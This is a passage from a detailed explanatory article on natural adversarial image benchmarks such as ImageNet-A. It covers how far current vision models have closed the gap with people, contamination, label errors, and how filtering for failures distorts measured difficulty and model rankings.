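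The 55.68% is an upper bound on what zooming could achieve with this network and these crops. A picture counts as solved if any crop gives the right label, but identifying that crop requires knowing the answer. Taesiri and colleagues also used the correct labels to pick the 36 crops, choosing those that together solved the most pictures. A working program has to choose a label without knowing the answer. When they averaged over the zoomed-in crops, ResNet-50 reached 6.23%. Taking the label from the crop with the highest confidence gave 16.11%, nearly 40 points below the upper bound.

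Comparing the network with chance becomes less useful as the number of crops grows. With all 324 crops, ResNet-50's upper bound is 66.68%, while independent random guesses would include the right label at least once for about 80% of pictures. The network does worse than guessing on this measure because it tends to give the same answer for overlapping crops.

The study also found a strong centre bias in ImageNet-A. Crops around the centre solved up to about 25 percentage points more pictures than crops at the worst other position, whereas position made little difference in ImageNet. A network can therefore score better on ImageNet-A just by zooming in on the centre, without getting better at recognising objects. This zooming helped every network trained only on ImageNet, but it lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. The researchers suspect that CLIP already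 does something equivalent to zooming internally. It may also need some background to recognise an object.

### Recognising an object in plain view

Li and colleagues made a further set, ImageNet-A-Plus, to see which errors remain when the background is no longer a problem. They removed pictures with very small objects and pictures that ResNet-50 could label correctly once cropped by hand. They then cropped the rest so that the object filled about as much of the frame as in ImageNet. The best network they tested, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, scored 49.57% on the remaining 3,286 pictures.

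Four people trained for a comparison test, but two dropped out because they could not reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 pictures from the new set. At least one was right on 92% of the pictures, so there were few that people could not recognize. The gap of nearly 30 points between people and the best network has little to do with finding the object. However, the estimate of that gap is based on two people, and the second round of filtering again selected against ResNet-50, which may share errors with other networks.

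Pose may explain some of the remaining difficulty. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. The renders are not natural adversarial examples, but they let the researchers turn an object while keeping everything else fixed. Google's Inception-v3 classifier correctly labelled 83% of the renders in ordinary views. When positions and orientations were drawn at random, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%.

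Some of that collapse comes from distance, because the random positions included far-away ones and the correct answers clustered near the camera. Orientation matters too, since the classifier was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. When it labelled a pose correctly, there was typically an error within a turn of about 8 to 10 degrees. ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with at least 90% confidence. Random orientation makes an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one, so none of these figures measures how often a camera would capture these poses.

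If networks fail on odd poses because photographs rarely show them, training on more odd poses should help. Alcorn and colleagues added renders of odd poses, made from thirty 3D models, to the training data of AlexNet, an older network. Its error rate on new poses of the same objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. The network had largely learned those particular models. Thirty is a small number, but *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that a large training set would require either huge numbers of photographs of unusual poses or a bigger library of good 3D models than exists.

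People handle these poses well if they have time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) showed rendered objects without a background and offered two possible names for each. People chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects, and the best of five vision networks for 70.1%. About half of the rotated pictures had fooled another network, EfficientNet, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the networks, but on the other half people were still nearly perfect and the best network scored 82%. When the picture appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, human accuracy dropped towards the level of the networks. This suggests that people with more time do further processing that these networks lack, although people in a hurry made different mistakes from the networks. One general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Flash,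 scored 97.7%, so not every AI system has this weakness.

### Finding the object or recognising it?

People get about 90% on ImageNet-A. Cropping the images to a hand-drawn box around the object closes 28% of ResNet-50's gap to human accuracy, 34% of ResNeXt-101's and 22% of EfficientNet-B7's. Finding the object therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of these networks' difficulty, a share that includes the benefit of seeing the object larger. The rest is difficulty in recognising an object that someone has already located. This division is approximate because the human figure is an estimate and cropping can also remove useful context.

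In the zoom study, ResNet-50 failed on all 324 crops for a third of the pictures. The share it could not recognize at any of these scales and positions is probably higher, because some pictures had a correct crop only by luck. When the crop was a box drawn around the object, the network labelled only a quarter of the pictures correctly. It therefore got roughly two fifths right from some other crop but not from that box. Nobody has shown how many of these it recognized because of the framing and how many it got right by luck.

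Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of the pictures in ImageNet-A, but it still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. If a few simple shortcuts caused most of the errors, this training would probably have helped, although 30 pictures per class may be too few for the model to unlearn them. Training first on ImageNet-21K, a more varied set of about 14 million pictures, raised accuracy from 2.17% to 11.41%.

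Some errors fit none of the proposed causes well. In pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted class changed erratically from frame to frame, and the wrong answers included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These changes resemble those caused by slightly rotating the rendered buses, but the resemblance doesn't explain why the networks are so unstable, which is still an open question.

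## Do these images still fool current models?

The best image models now name the object correctly in most ImageNet-A photographs. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's largest Perception Encoder, released in April 2025, scores 92.6%, compared with an estimated score of about 90% for people. But small models still get 38% to 55% of the pictures wrong. Images selected because a newer model failed on them also fool other models.

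### From 2% to 93%

Hendrycks and colleagues first changed how they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The most successful method, CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 7.3%. Training the network to withstand deliberately crafted changes to pictures lowered accuracy to 1.68%. New designs helped more. Res2Net, a modified ResNet, reached 14.59% at about the size of ResNet-50 and 22.4% with 152 layers. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%, although part of its lead may come from a training method that blends pictures. All these networks were trained only on ImageNet.

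The next large gain came with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One part of it, the image encoder, turns a picture x into a list of numbers u(x), and a text encoder turns a caption t into a list v(t) of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture and dissimilar when it doesn't. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class c, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and picks the class whose caption matches best:

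prediction = the class c that maximises u(x) · v(t_c) / (‖u(x)‖ ‖v(t_c)‖).

CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning it needs no labelled pictures from the benchmark. In tests by Taesiri and colleagues, a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, scored 71.28% on ImageNet-A. It scored 75.03% on the ordinary ImageNet test, slightly below ResNet-50's 75.75%, so the difference between the two models on ImageNet-A could not have been predicted from the ordinary test.

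CoCa and LiT-22B, two earlier Google models trained on a private image collection, passed 90% accuracy before Perception Encoder appeared. The table shows the zero-shot accuracy, in percent, that Bolya and colleagues reported in their comparison of more recent encoders.

| Encoder | Parameters in image encoder | Input size (pixels) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
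| SigLIP2-B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.2 | 55.0 |
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.4 | 62.4 |
| SigLIP2-L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 1.1 billion | 384 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4 | 92.6 |

Later evaluations have not clearly raised the record. SigLIP2 did best overall in the April 2026 audit, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, but Perception Encoder was not included. Developers of chat models may not test the finished model on ImageNet-A. For example, ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives an ImageNet-A score of 85.5% for the model's image encoder, then evaluates the complete model on other benchmarks.

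### Is ImageNet-A now easier than ImageNet?

The largest Perception Encoder scores seven points higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, but the comparison is unfair as a measure of how hard the images are. The encoder chooses among 200 classes on ImageNet-A and 1,000 on ImageNet, and the 1,000 include look-alike classes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out of ImageNet-A.

Errors in ImageNet's labels also lower scores. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that SigLIP2-g-opt scores 85.0% on the original ImageNet validation set and 92.9% on a cleaner version of it. The same model scores 90.5% on ImageNet-A. With better labels, ordinary pictures are again easier for this model than ImageNet-A, even with five times as many classes.

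A fair comparison would use ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. Older classifiers already score 90% or more on those, so an encoder as good as Perception Encoder G should score considerably higher. ImageNet-A is probably still harder than ordinary photographs for the best encoders, but by a few percentage points, down from about ninety.

The 92.6% score is also not enough to conclude that the encoder recognizes images better than people do. The human figure is an estimate based on the graduate students who built the set. The encoder got about 555 pictures wrong, and some of those probably have a wrong or debatable label.

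### Small encoders still fail

The smallest Perception Encoder scores 7 points lower than the largest on ImageNet and 30 points lower on ImageNet-A, where its error rate is five times as high (37.6% versus 7.4%). Its smaller input size may explain some of this gap, but it also had an advantage because Bolya and colleagues trained it to imitate the largest encoder.

This matters for phones, cameras and other devices with limited computing power. Engineers who compare the two encoders only on ImageNet would expect a modest loss from choosing the small one, but the loss on ImageNet-A is much larger. Small encoders can also score almost the same on ImageNet and differ on ImageNet-A, as SigLIP2-B and Perception Encoder B do, with gaps of less than 0.2 points and more than 7 points respectively.

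A larger model doesn't always score higher on ImageNet-A. In figures from ByteDance Seed, OpenCLIP-G/14 gets 69.3% with 1.8 billion parameters, while ByteDance's own encoder gets 85.5% with 0.5 billion. EVA-CLIP-18B, with 17.5 billion, gets 87.3%, only 1.8 points more than ByteDance's encoder. Better training can evidently make up for a large difference in size.

### What explains the gains?

More varied training data is the best-supported explanation. CLIP ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 score almost the same on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on a far wider range of pictures and does far better on ImageNet-A. The two models also differ in size and design. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) includes a cleaner comparison, which keeps the network the same and changes only its training. A smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, gets 68.4% on ImageNet and 50.1% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary further training on ImageNet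 raises its ImageNet score to 81.3% but lowers its ImageNet-A score to 36.6%. The model improves on the narrow set of pictures used in the further training and loses some of its ability on others.

The same training lowers accuracy from 54.9% to 42.1% on ImageNet-A-Plus, whose pictures Li and colleagues cropped so that the object fills more of the frame. So the loss involves recognising objects as well as finding them. WiSE-FT, which averages the model's weights from before and after the extra training, avoids most of the loss. The averaged model reaches 82.5% on ImageNet and still scores 47.6% on ImageNet-A.

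Bolya and colleagues trained their largest encoder on still pictures, then trained it further, mainly on 22 million captioned videos. The further training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 91.2% to 92.6%, but on ImageNet by only 0.2 points. Videos show objects from changing angles and at awkward moments, which may be why they helped more with unusual photographs, though the researchers did not isolate that cause.

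Better training on the same data also helps. Bolya and colleagues started from a standard CLIP recipe with 2.3 billion picture-caption pairs and changed one thing at a time. Six of the changes, including larger training batches and heavier random cropping, together raised the average score on six benchmarks, one of which was ImageNet-A, by 5.7 points. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that such methods barely helped ResNet-50. The methods may work better when the underlying data is already varied, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

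Higher resolution contributes less. Many objects in ImageNet-A are small, so extra pixels should help more there than on ImageNet. Raising EVA-CLIP-18B's input size from 224 to 336 pixels increases its accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% on ImageNet-A, but only from 83.8% to 83.9% on ImageNet. High resolution is not necessary for a high score, however, since LiT-22B reached 90.1% on ImageNet-A with 224-pixel images, the size ResNet-50 normally uses.

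### Have the models already seen the pictures?

Contamination, meaning that test pictures were in the training data, could also explain the newer encoders' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-A. The benchmark's photographs came from public websites, and these encoders were trained on billions of pictures collected from the web. The training data could have included a test photograph from its original page, with a caption naming the animal, or from a copy of the benchmark. Either would inflate zero-shot accuracy.

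The evidence from further training on ImageNet doesn't rule out the possibility that CLIP memorised some of the test pictures. The extra training could have erased any memorised pictures along with CLIP's more general knowledge, and losing either would lower accuracy.

Results on ObjectNet are more useful because its photographs were taken for the benchmark, so they were not already on the web with helpful captions. They are smartphone photographs of household objects, with deliberately varied viewpoints and backgrounds. On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, ResNet-50 scores 36.2%, CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 66.3%, and the largest Perception Encoder scores 88.2%. Models could still have learned from copies of ObjectNet posted after its release. But there was much less opportunity for contamination than with ImageNet-A, so the large improvement on ObjectNet suggests that most of the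 improvement on ImageNet-A is genuine too.

Training on a picture is also not enough for a model to classify it correctly. Perception Encoder B and G learned from the same 5.4 billion picture-caption pairs, and the smaller model, B, still misclassifies more than a third of ImageNet-A. This comparison is limited evidence, because larger networks can memorise more. A direct test would search the training data for ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs and compare accuracy on those found with accuracy on the rest. Until someone does that for the leading encoders, 92.6% is best read as an upper estimate of their accuracy on new photographs of the same kind.

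### Images that newer models got wrong

ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50, a 2015 design, misclassified. Current models could do better on these images and still fail on different ones. The obvious way to find out is to repeat the filtering with a newer model.

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard in 2023, using CLIP ViT-L/14 as the filter model. They took images from seven existing benchmarks and kept those that CLIP got wrong at all 324 of their zoom settings. Other leading classifiers with 224-pixel inputs score below 19% on the dataset. So CLIP's failures transfer to other models, as ResNet-50's did.

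ImageNet-Hard is only partly a set of natural adversarial examples. Its source benchmarks include black-and-white sketches and artistic renditions as well as unmodified photographs. CLIP failed at every zoom setting on 11% of the sketches but only 1.55% of ImageNet-A, so ImageNet-A contributed at most about 116 images to ImageNet-Hard.

Problems with the original labels accounted for more than half of CLIP's apparent failures on ordinary ImageNet pictures. CLIP failed at every setting on 3.2% of these pictures when judged by the original labels, but on 1.2% when the researchers also accepted answers from a corrected set. They also found that some of the ordinary pictures that all the ImageNet-trained networks got wrong were too dark or blurred to give enough information. People might get many of those wrong too, so a score below 19% doesn't show an 80-point gap between models and people.

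*NaturalBench* has a better human comparison. Its unmodified photographs include the pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 mixed up and a later batch selected with a version of CLIP for long captions. The table shows how often people and models answered a single question correctly and how often they got all four answers in an item right.

| | Single answers (%) | All four answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 |
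| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 6.3 |

On single answers, o3 made five to six times as many mistakes as people did. Several generations of models have followed o3, which dates from early 2025, so the gap may be much smaller now.

Part of the problem is that models prefer certain answers, such as "yes". The researchers measured this using the probability a model gives to each possible answer. Each item has four correct answers, two of each kind, so they shifted the cut-off between the two kinds until the model gave each one twice per item. GPT-4o's score for getting all four right rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, which shows that it had picked up many of the visual differences that its normal answers failed to reflect. This adjustment doesn't solve the problem in practice, because someone asking about a single photograph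 doesn't know how the answers should balance.

Contamination could also affect these scores. Further training on half of *NaturalBench* improved GPT-4o's score on the other half by about 10 points. Training on the pictures without the questions seems to help less. InternLM-XC2-7B had trained on the Flickr30K photographs that supply part of the benchmark, but got all four answers right only 26.5% of the time.

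### Evaluations from 2026

The April 2026 audit tests 22 models on three sets of difficult images, but only ImageNet-A consists of natural adversarial examples. RTA-100 contains photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a label naming a different object. The third set contains AI-generated images of animals, whose prompts were generated and revised by a search until more than 84% of the resulting pictures fooled a target classifier. RTA-100 and the AI-generated set both consist of crafted adversarial examples in the sense used here, and the human figure of about 90% applies only to ImageNet-A.

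CLIP's accuracy on the generated animals was 38.25%. Versions of CLIP given extra training to resist small, deliberately crafted image changes averaged 34.17% accuracy on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the same effect in ResNet-50. Training against crafted adversarial inputs can therefore still make a model worse on naturally occurring ones, even if the model learned from web data.

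In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) used more recent failures. In October 2025 they asked students on a graduate AI course for questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. They removed duplicates and questions that were too easy or too hard, which left 235. About 43 of these require the model to look at a picture and answer in words. The pictures did not have to be unmodified photographs.

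Models from around the time of the collection did poorly on those 43 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 36.0% over four attempts and GPT-5 averaged 37.8%. Their successors in the July 2026 evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored 66.9% and 58.7%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the students had picked questions that the older models failed. Counting objects remained difficult, and no model scored above 57% on the 21 questions that required it.

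Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline, so "easy for people" is the judgement of the students and the reviewers. There are also too few picture questions to rank the leading models reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, and each score has a standard error of more than 6 points. The results do show that models released in 2026 still make visual mistakes on questions that people consider simple.

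The available results for the models of autumn 2026 come from tests that are less like ordinary photographs. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws, folded shapes and counting points. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of those that departed from the standard pattern. Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3% and 48.7%. The puzzles were not selected from photographs that a model had misclassified, and a model can be weak at jigsaws and still recognise a dragonfly next to a shovel. To learn whether ordinary photographs fool these models as badly as ImageNet-A once fooled ResNet-50, someone would have to repeat ImageNet-A's selection procedure on a large new pool of photographs, using one of these models as the filter.

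## Does filtering for failures make them look more common than they are?

Filtering makes failures look more common if a reader mistakes the error rate on a filtered set for the failure rate on ordinary photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 gets about 98% of ImageNet-A wrong, but ImageNet-A contains only the pictures left after a search that discarded almost all the others. Filtering can also make the pictures seem harder than they will be for later models, and it raises the share of pictures with wrong labels.

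### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues published the counts at each stage for one class.

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs | Share of those downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| Left by the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Shortlisted after the cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

The dragonflies in ImageNet-A therefore make up about one in a thousand of the photographs the researchers started with. That share is a minimum rather than an estimate of prevalence, since Hendrycks and colleagues write that with more time they could have selected hundreds more from the shortlist. The shortlist was itself kept short by a cap of 15 pictures for each type of confusion, so its 1,452 pictures must cover at least 97 different wrong labels. If a thousand of the 8,925 pictures had shared one common mistake,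 the cap would have removed 985 of them.

The 11.0% isn't the prevalence of natural adversarial examples either, because the 8,925 pictures presumably include blurred photographs, distant specks and wrong labels, and people would fail on those too. If a fifth of the pictures showed a clearly recognisable dragonfly, the prevalence would be 2.2%, but the true fraction is unknown.

These figures come from one class on one website. ImageNet-A averages 37.5 pictures per class, so dragonflies, with 80, may not be typical. People who post to a nature site also differ from people taking snapshots at home in what they photograph and how.

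### What accuracy on a filtered set measures

Call the filter model f and some other model g. A filtered set measures, roughly, P(g wrong | f wrong), the chance that g fails on a picture given that f failed on it. Someone who plans to use g wants to know P(g wrong). The two are related by

P(g wrong) = P(g wrong | f wrong) · P(f wrong) + P(g wrong | f right) · P(f right).

For the dragonflies, P(f wrong) is about 0.11. DenseNet-121's error rate on the whole of ImageNet-A, 0.98, can stand in for P(g wrong | f wrong), which makes the first product about 0.108. The second product depends on DenseNet-121's error rate on the 72,488 photographs that the filter discarded. Its overall failure rate would be 12.6% if it got 2% of those wrong, and 28.6% if it got 20% wrong. ImageNet-A contains none of the discarded photographs, so we can't use scores on it to determine which figure is closer to the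 true rate.

The pool's failure rate is just as necessary, because near-zero accuracy on the final set doesn't show how often ResNet-50 failed on the pool. If the researchers had downloaded another million dragonfly photographs, all easy enough for ResNet-50 to get right, the filter would have discarded them all. ImageNet-A would contain the same 80 dragonflies and every model would get the same score, but ResNet-50's failure rate on the pool would have been 0.8% instead of 11.0%.

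Using 0.98 for all 8,925 pictures is also doubtful, because later steps changed the mix. The students chose clear pictures, which DenseNet-121 may classify more accurately than the blurred ones they rejected. The limit on confidence in the correct class worked in the other direction by removing near misses. Calculating g's failure rate from its ImageNet-A score would require knowing the effect of each step. Running g on a random sample of the unfiltered pool would be much simpler. With 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, an 11% failure rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

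The failures in filtered sets transfer to other models, which gives defenders of those sets a good answer to the objection that the filter just collected the quirks of ResNet-50. But transfer doesn't show how common such pictures are, because every model can share a very rare failure. Shared errors are also normal on ordinary ImageNet pictures. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites evidence that the errors of independently trained models correlate much more than their accuracy alone would explain. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that a more accurate model's mistakes are typically a subset of a less accurate model's.

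### Difficulty depends on the filter model

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared the accuracy of 204 ImageNet models on ImageNet-A with their accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes. The plot has a sharp bend, which they call a "knee", at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Models that do worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures score close to the chance level of 0.5% on ImageNet-A. Among the more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ordinary pictures corresponds to at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

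In the full results from Hendrycks and colleagues, the weaker models' scores on ImageNet-A differ little. AlexNet, a 2012 network that is far less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, scores 1.77%, and a newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17%. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are only slightly better than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures but reach 4.72% and 6.05% on ImageNet-A.

Simple arithmetic predicts a bend of this kind. Suppose that the filter model gets a share r of the pool wrong, and that a better model gets a smaller share r′ wrong, all of them pictures that the filter model also got wrong. The better model's accuracy on the filtered set is then

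(r − r′) / r.

If r is 10%, a model one point better than the filter model on the pool scores 10% on the filtered set, and a model two points better scores 20%. Any worse model that repeats all of the filter model's mistakes scores zero. Real models' mistakes don't nest this neatly, and ImageNet-A's photographs came from different sources than ImageNet's, so the match with the observed eight points is only rough. Still, models can improve sharply on a filtered set without any special skill at hard pictures, simply because the set consists of an earlier model's failures.

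The bend matters for anyone who wants to credit a model with robustness. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model m as

ρ(m) = acc₂(m) − β(acc₁(m)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted-test accuracy expected of an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. On ImageNet-A they had to fit β as two lines that meet at ResNet-50. On the steep line, a model that is two points better on ordinary pictures should gain at least 16 points on ImageNet-A. A gain of 16 points would then be no evidence of extra robustness, although it looks impressive.

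Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. Accuracy falls less at first on new, unfiltered test sets, but later models close the gap slowly. They cite Swag, a filtered test of common sense from language research, as further evidence that a filtered test may be hard only for a specific class of existing models. At its release, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

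Many of the pictures in ImageNet-A were hard for more than one generation of models, not just for ResNet-50. DeiT-base, which has a quite different design, still got more than 70% of the dataset wrong, and small encoders released in 2025 get 38% to 55% wrong. The early accuracy scores near 2% did exaggerate how hard the pictures would remain.

### Wrong labels pass through the filter

When a picture has the wrong label, a model that names the object correctly appears to fail, and the filter keeps the picture. Let e be the share of the pool with wrong labels and p the filter model's error rate on correctly labelled pictures. Assume that the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the label. The filter then keeps all of the mislabelled pictures but only a fraction p of the others, so the mislabelled share after filtering is

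e / (e + (1 − e)p).

With e = 1% and p = 10%, filtering raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%.

An e of 1% is reasonable for flagrant errors. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that, for 150 of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, no annotator thought the picture contained the labelled object. In a more detailed round of annotation, the number was 119. Stricter standards for a correct label give much higher error rates, and the user-supplied labels on iNaturalist and Flickr may be more or less accurate than ImageNet's.

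The problem gets worse as the filter model improves. If p falls to 1% and e stays at 1%, half of the pictures that pass the filter have wrong labels. Anyone who repeats the ImageNet-A procedure with a leading current model should therefore expect many label errors among the candidates, and will need to check them more carefully than the original students did.

Vasudevan and colleagues measured the effect directly. They tested a large classifier, ViT-3B, on part of the ImageNet validation set for which earlier experts had already listed all the acceptable labels they could find. The classifier still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them and decided that 298, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the prediction was correct or arguable or the label was wrong. In one case, the classifier predicted "fly" for an image labeled "bee". The insect was a bee-fly, which is a type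 of fly. In another, the classifier predicted "taxi" for a yellow car with no other sign of being one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the prediction was right.

Of the 378 mistakes that remained, the panel rated 41% as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. That is about 154 of the original 676 pictures, so filtering with ViT-3B and skipping the review would have overstated the number of major mistakes more than fourfold.

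Two other studies also suggest that filtering for a model's apparent mistakes selects pictures with wrong labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters reviewed predictions that had been scored as mistakes. They judged "not a mistake" much more often when the predictions had been scored against the original ImageNet labels than against corrected ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) flagged about 11% of the ImageNet validation set because the labels conflicted with a model's predictions. The paper's totals imply that roughly half of the flagged pictures had label errors, compared with about 16% of the rest. The first figure comes from crowd workers and the second from experts, so the comparison is rough.

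### How many ImageNet-A labels are wrong?

Hand selection should have removed most of the wrong labels from ImageNet-A. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimate that at least 433 remain. They used two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and considered only the pictures on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet pictures from the relevant classes, this shared answer contradicted the researchers' corrected labels 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A the models agreed on 3,541 of the 7,500 pictures, and their answer contradicted the label 14.80% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to wrong labels:

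(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433.

This would be 5.8% of the whole set. They call it a lower bound because it excludes any wrong labels among the 3,959 pictures on which the models disagreed.

The calculation assumes that the two models are both wrong as often on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet. This is hard to accept, because researchers selected the ImageNet-A pictures for misleading classifiers. If both models are wrong on 5% of the pictures they agree on, the estimate falls to 347, and at 10% it falls to 170.

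Volkov and colleagues chose these two models because their errors were supposedly uncorrelated, citing *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Its main results are accuracies on different categories of picture, which do not measure how often two models make the same mistake. In one of its examples, GPT-4o and a large SigLIP 2 model made the same mistake, both answering "scuba diver" for a photograph whose corrected labels are T-shirt, sunglasses and bubble.

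The two datasets are also scored differently. The corrected ImageNet labels often list several objects, any of which counts as right, while ImageNet-A has only one label per picture. If an ImageNet-A picture contains a second object, an answer naming that object can contradict an accurate label. The students tried to avoid such pictures, which limits the problem. Some contradictions may also come from the matching, because GPT-5.4 answered in its own words and the researchers matched its answer to the nearest class name.

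The largest Perception Encoder disagrees with only about 555 of the ImageNet-A labels. If 433 labels were plainly wrong, the encoder should disagree with nearly all of them. Label errors would then make up 78% of its apparent mistakes, leaving only about 120 real mistakes in 7,500 difficult photographs. This is possible, since label errors make up a growing share of apparent failures as models improve. It seems more likely that many of the 433 labels are incomplete or debatable but still the best choice among the 200 classes.

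"At least 433" is therefore too confident, though a few per cent of the labels could plausibly be wrong or incomplete. Checking the 524 or so pictures where the models agree on an answer that contradicts the label could settle most of the question.

Label errors on this scale hardly affect the original finding. Even if 433 labels are wrong, DenseNet-121 misclassified about 98% of the correctly labelled pictures. The errors matter much more for current models, because with 5.8% of the labels wrong, a perfect classifier would score only about 94%, and the best published score is 92.6%.

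### Distorted rankings

Engineers also use test sets to choose between models, and filtering can change how those models rank. The best evidence comes from language research. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn, then ranked all 18 on every filtered version. The ranking changed with the choice of filter model, especially on the two tests of how a pair of sentences are related. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose.

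Some of this reshuffling is noise. On those two tests, every model scored between 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, so a few extra correct answers could move a model several places. The researchers offer this as a milder explanation than concluding that filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models. Noise doesn't explain why models consistently lost places on the sets they had been used to filter.

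The researchers also examined tests for which people had written questions specifically to fool RoBERTa-large, and that model scored well below chance on some of them. A model that had learned nothing useful would score about as well as random guessing, so scores below chance are a sign that somebody selected the questions using that model's errors. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues tested likewise scored below chance, getting 0.0% where guessing would get 0.5%.

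ImageNet-A may also distort the ranking of models. VGG16 and a version of VGG19 are older than ResNet-50 and less accurate on ImageNet, but they score 2.63% and 2.95% on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.17% for a new ResNet-50. Both gaps are tiny. VGG16's lead could be chance, but VGG19's probably isn't, and it is consistent with the filter putting networks with the same architecture as the filter at a disadvantage.

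In the language experiments, filtering also favoured examples that people disagree about. Five crowd workers had labelled each example in the sentence-pair tests. The stronger the filter model, the less the workers agreed on the examples it left, while they agreed strongly on the examples that any filter removed in its first round. The low-agreement examples could be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers could not tell which. They suggest that filtering with several models at once might be fairer to each model, but expect that it would still favour disputed examples. They advise testing a wide range of models and never measuring a filtered set's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

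### Can anyone correct for the filtering?

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, worked out when it is possible to convert a score on a hard test back into a score on the original pictures. Their method gives each picture a difficulty h, based on how many earlier models got it wrong. A model's overall accuracy is then

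accuracy = Σₕ p(h) · R(h),

where p(h) is the share of pictures at difficulty h and R(h) is the model's accuracy on them. If the makers of a test add hard pictures but choose them at random within each level of difficulty, p(h) changes and R(h) stays the same. Anyone who knows the original p(h) can undo the change.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of easy pictures and 50% of hard ones. It scores 74.5% on a test where half the pictures are hard, but 94.1% on the original pictures if only a tenth of them are hard.

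The method worked well on collections of very small images. On a version of CIFAR10, a set of everyday objects in ten classes, with extra hard pictures, one network scored 69.05%. Reweighting predicted a score of 76.42% on the original pictures, and the measured score was 76.69%. The prediction could be wrong when the researchers also chose equal numbers of hard pictures from each class. For a simple network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the predicted score was 78.75%, but the measured score was 74.97%. Balancing the classes changed which pictures represented each level of difficulty.

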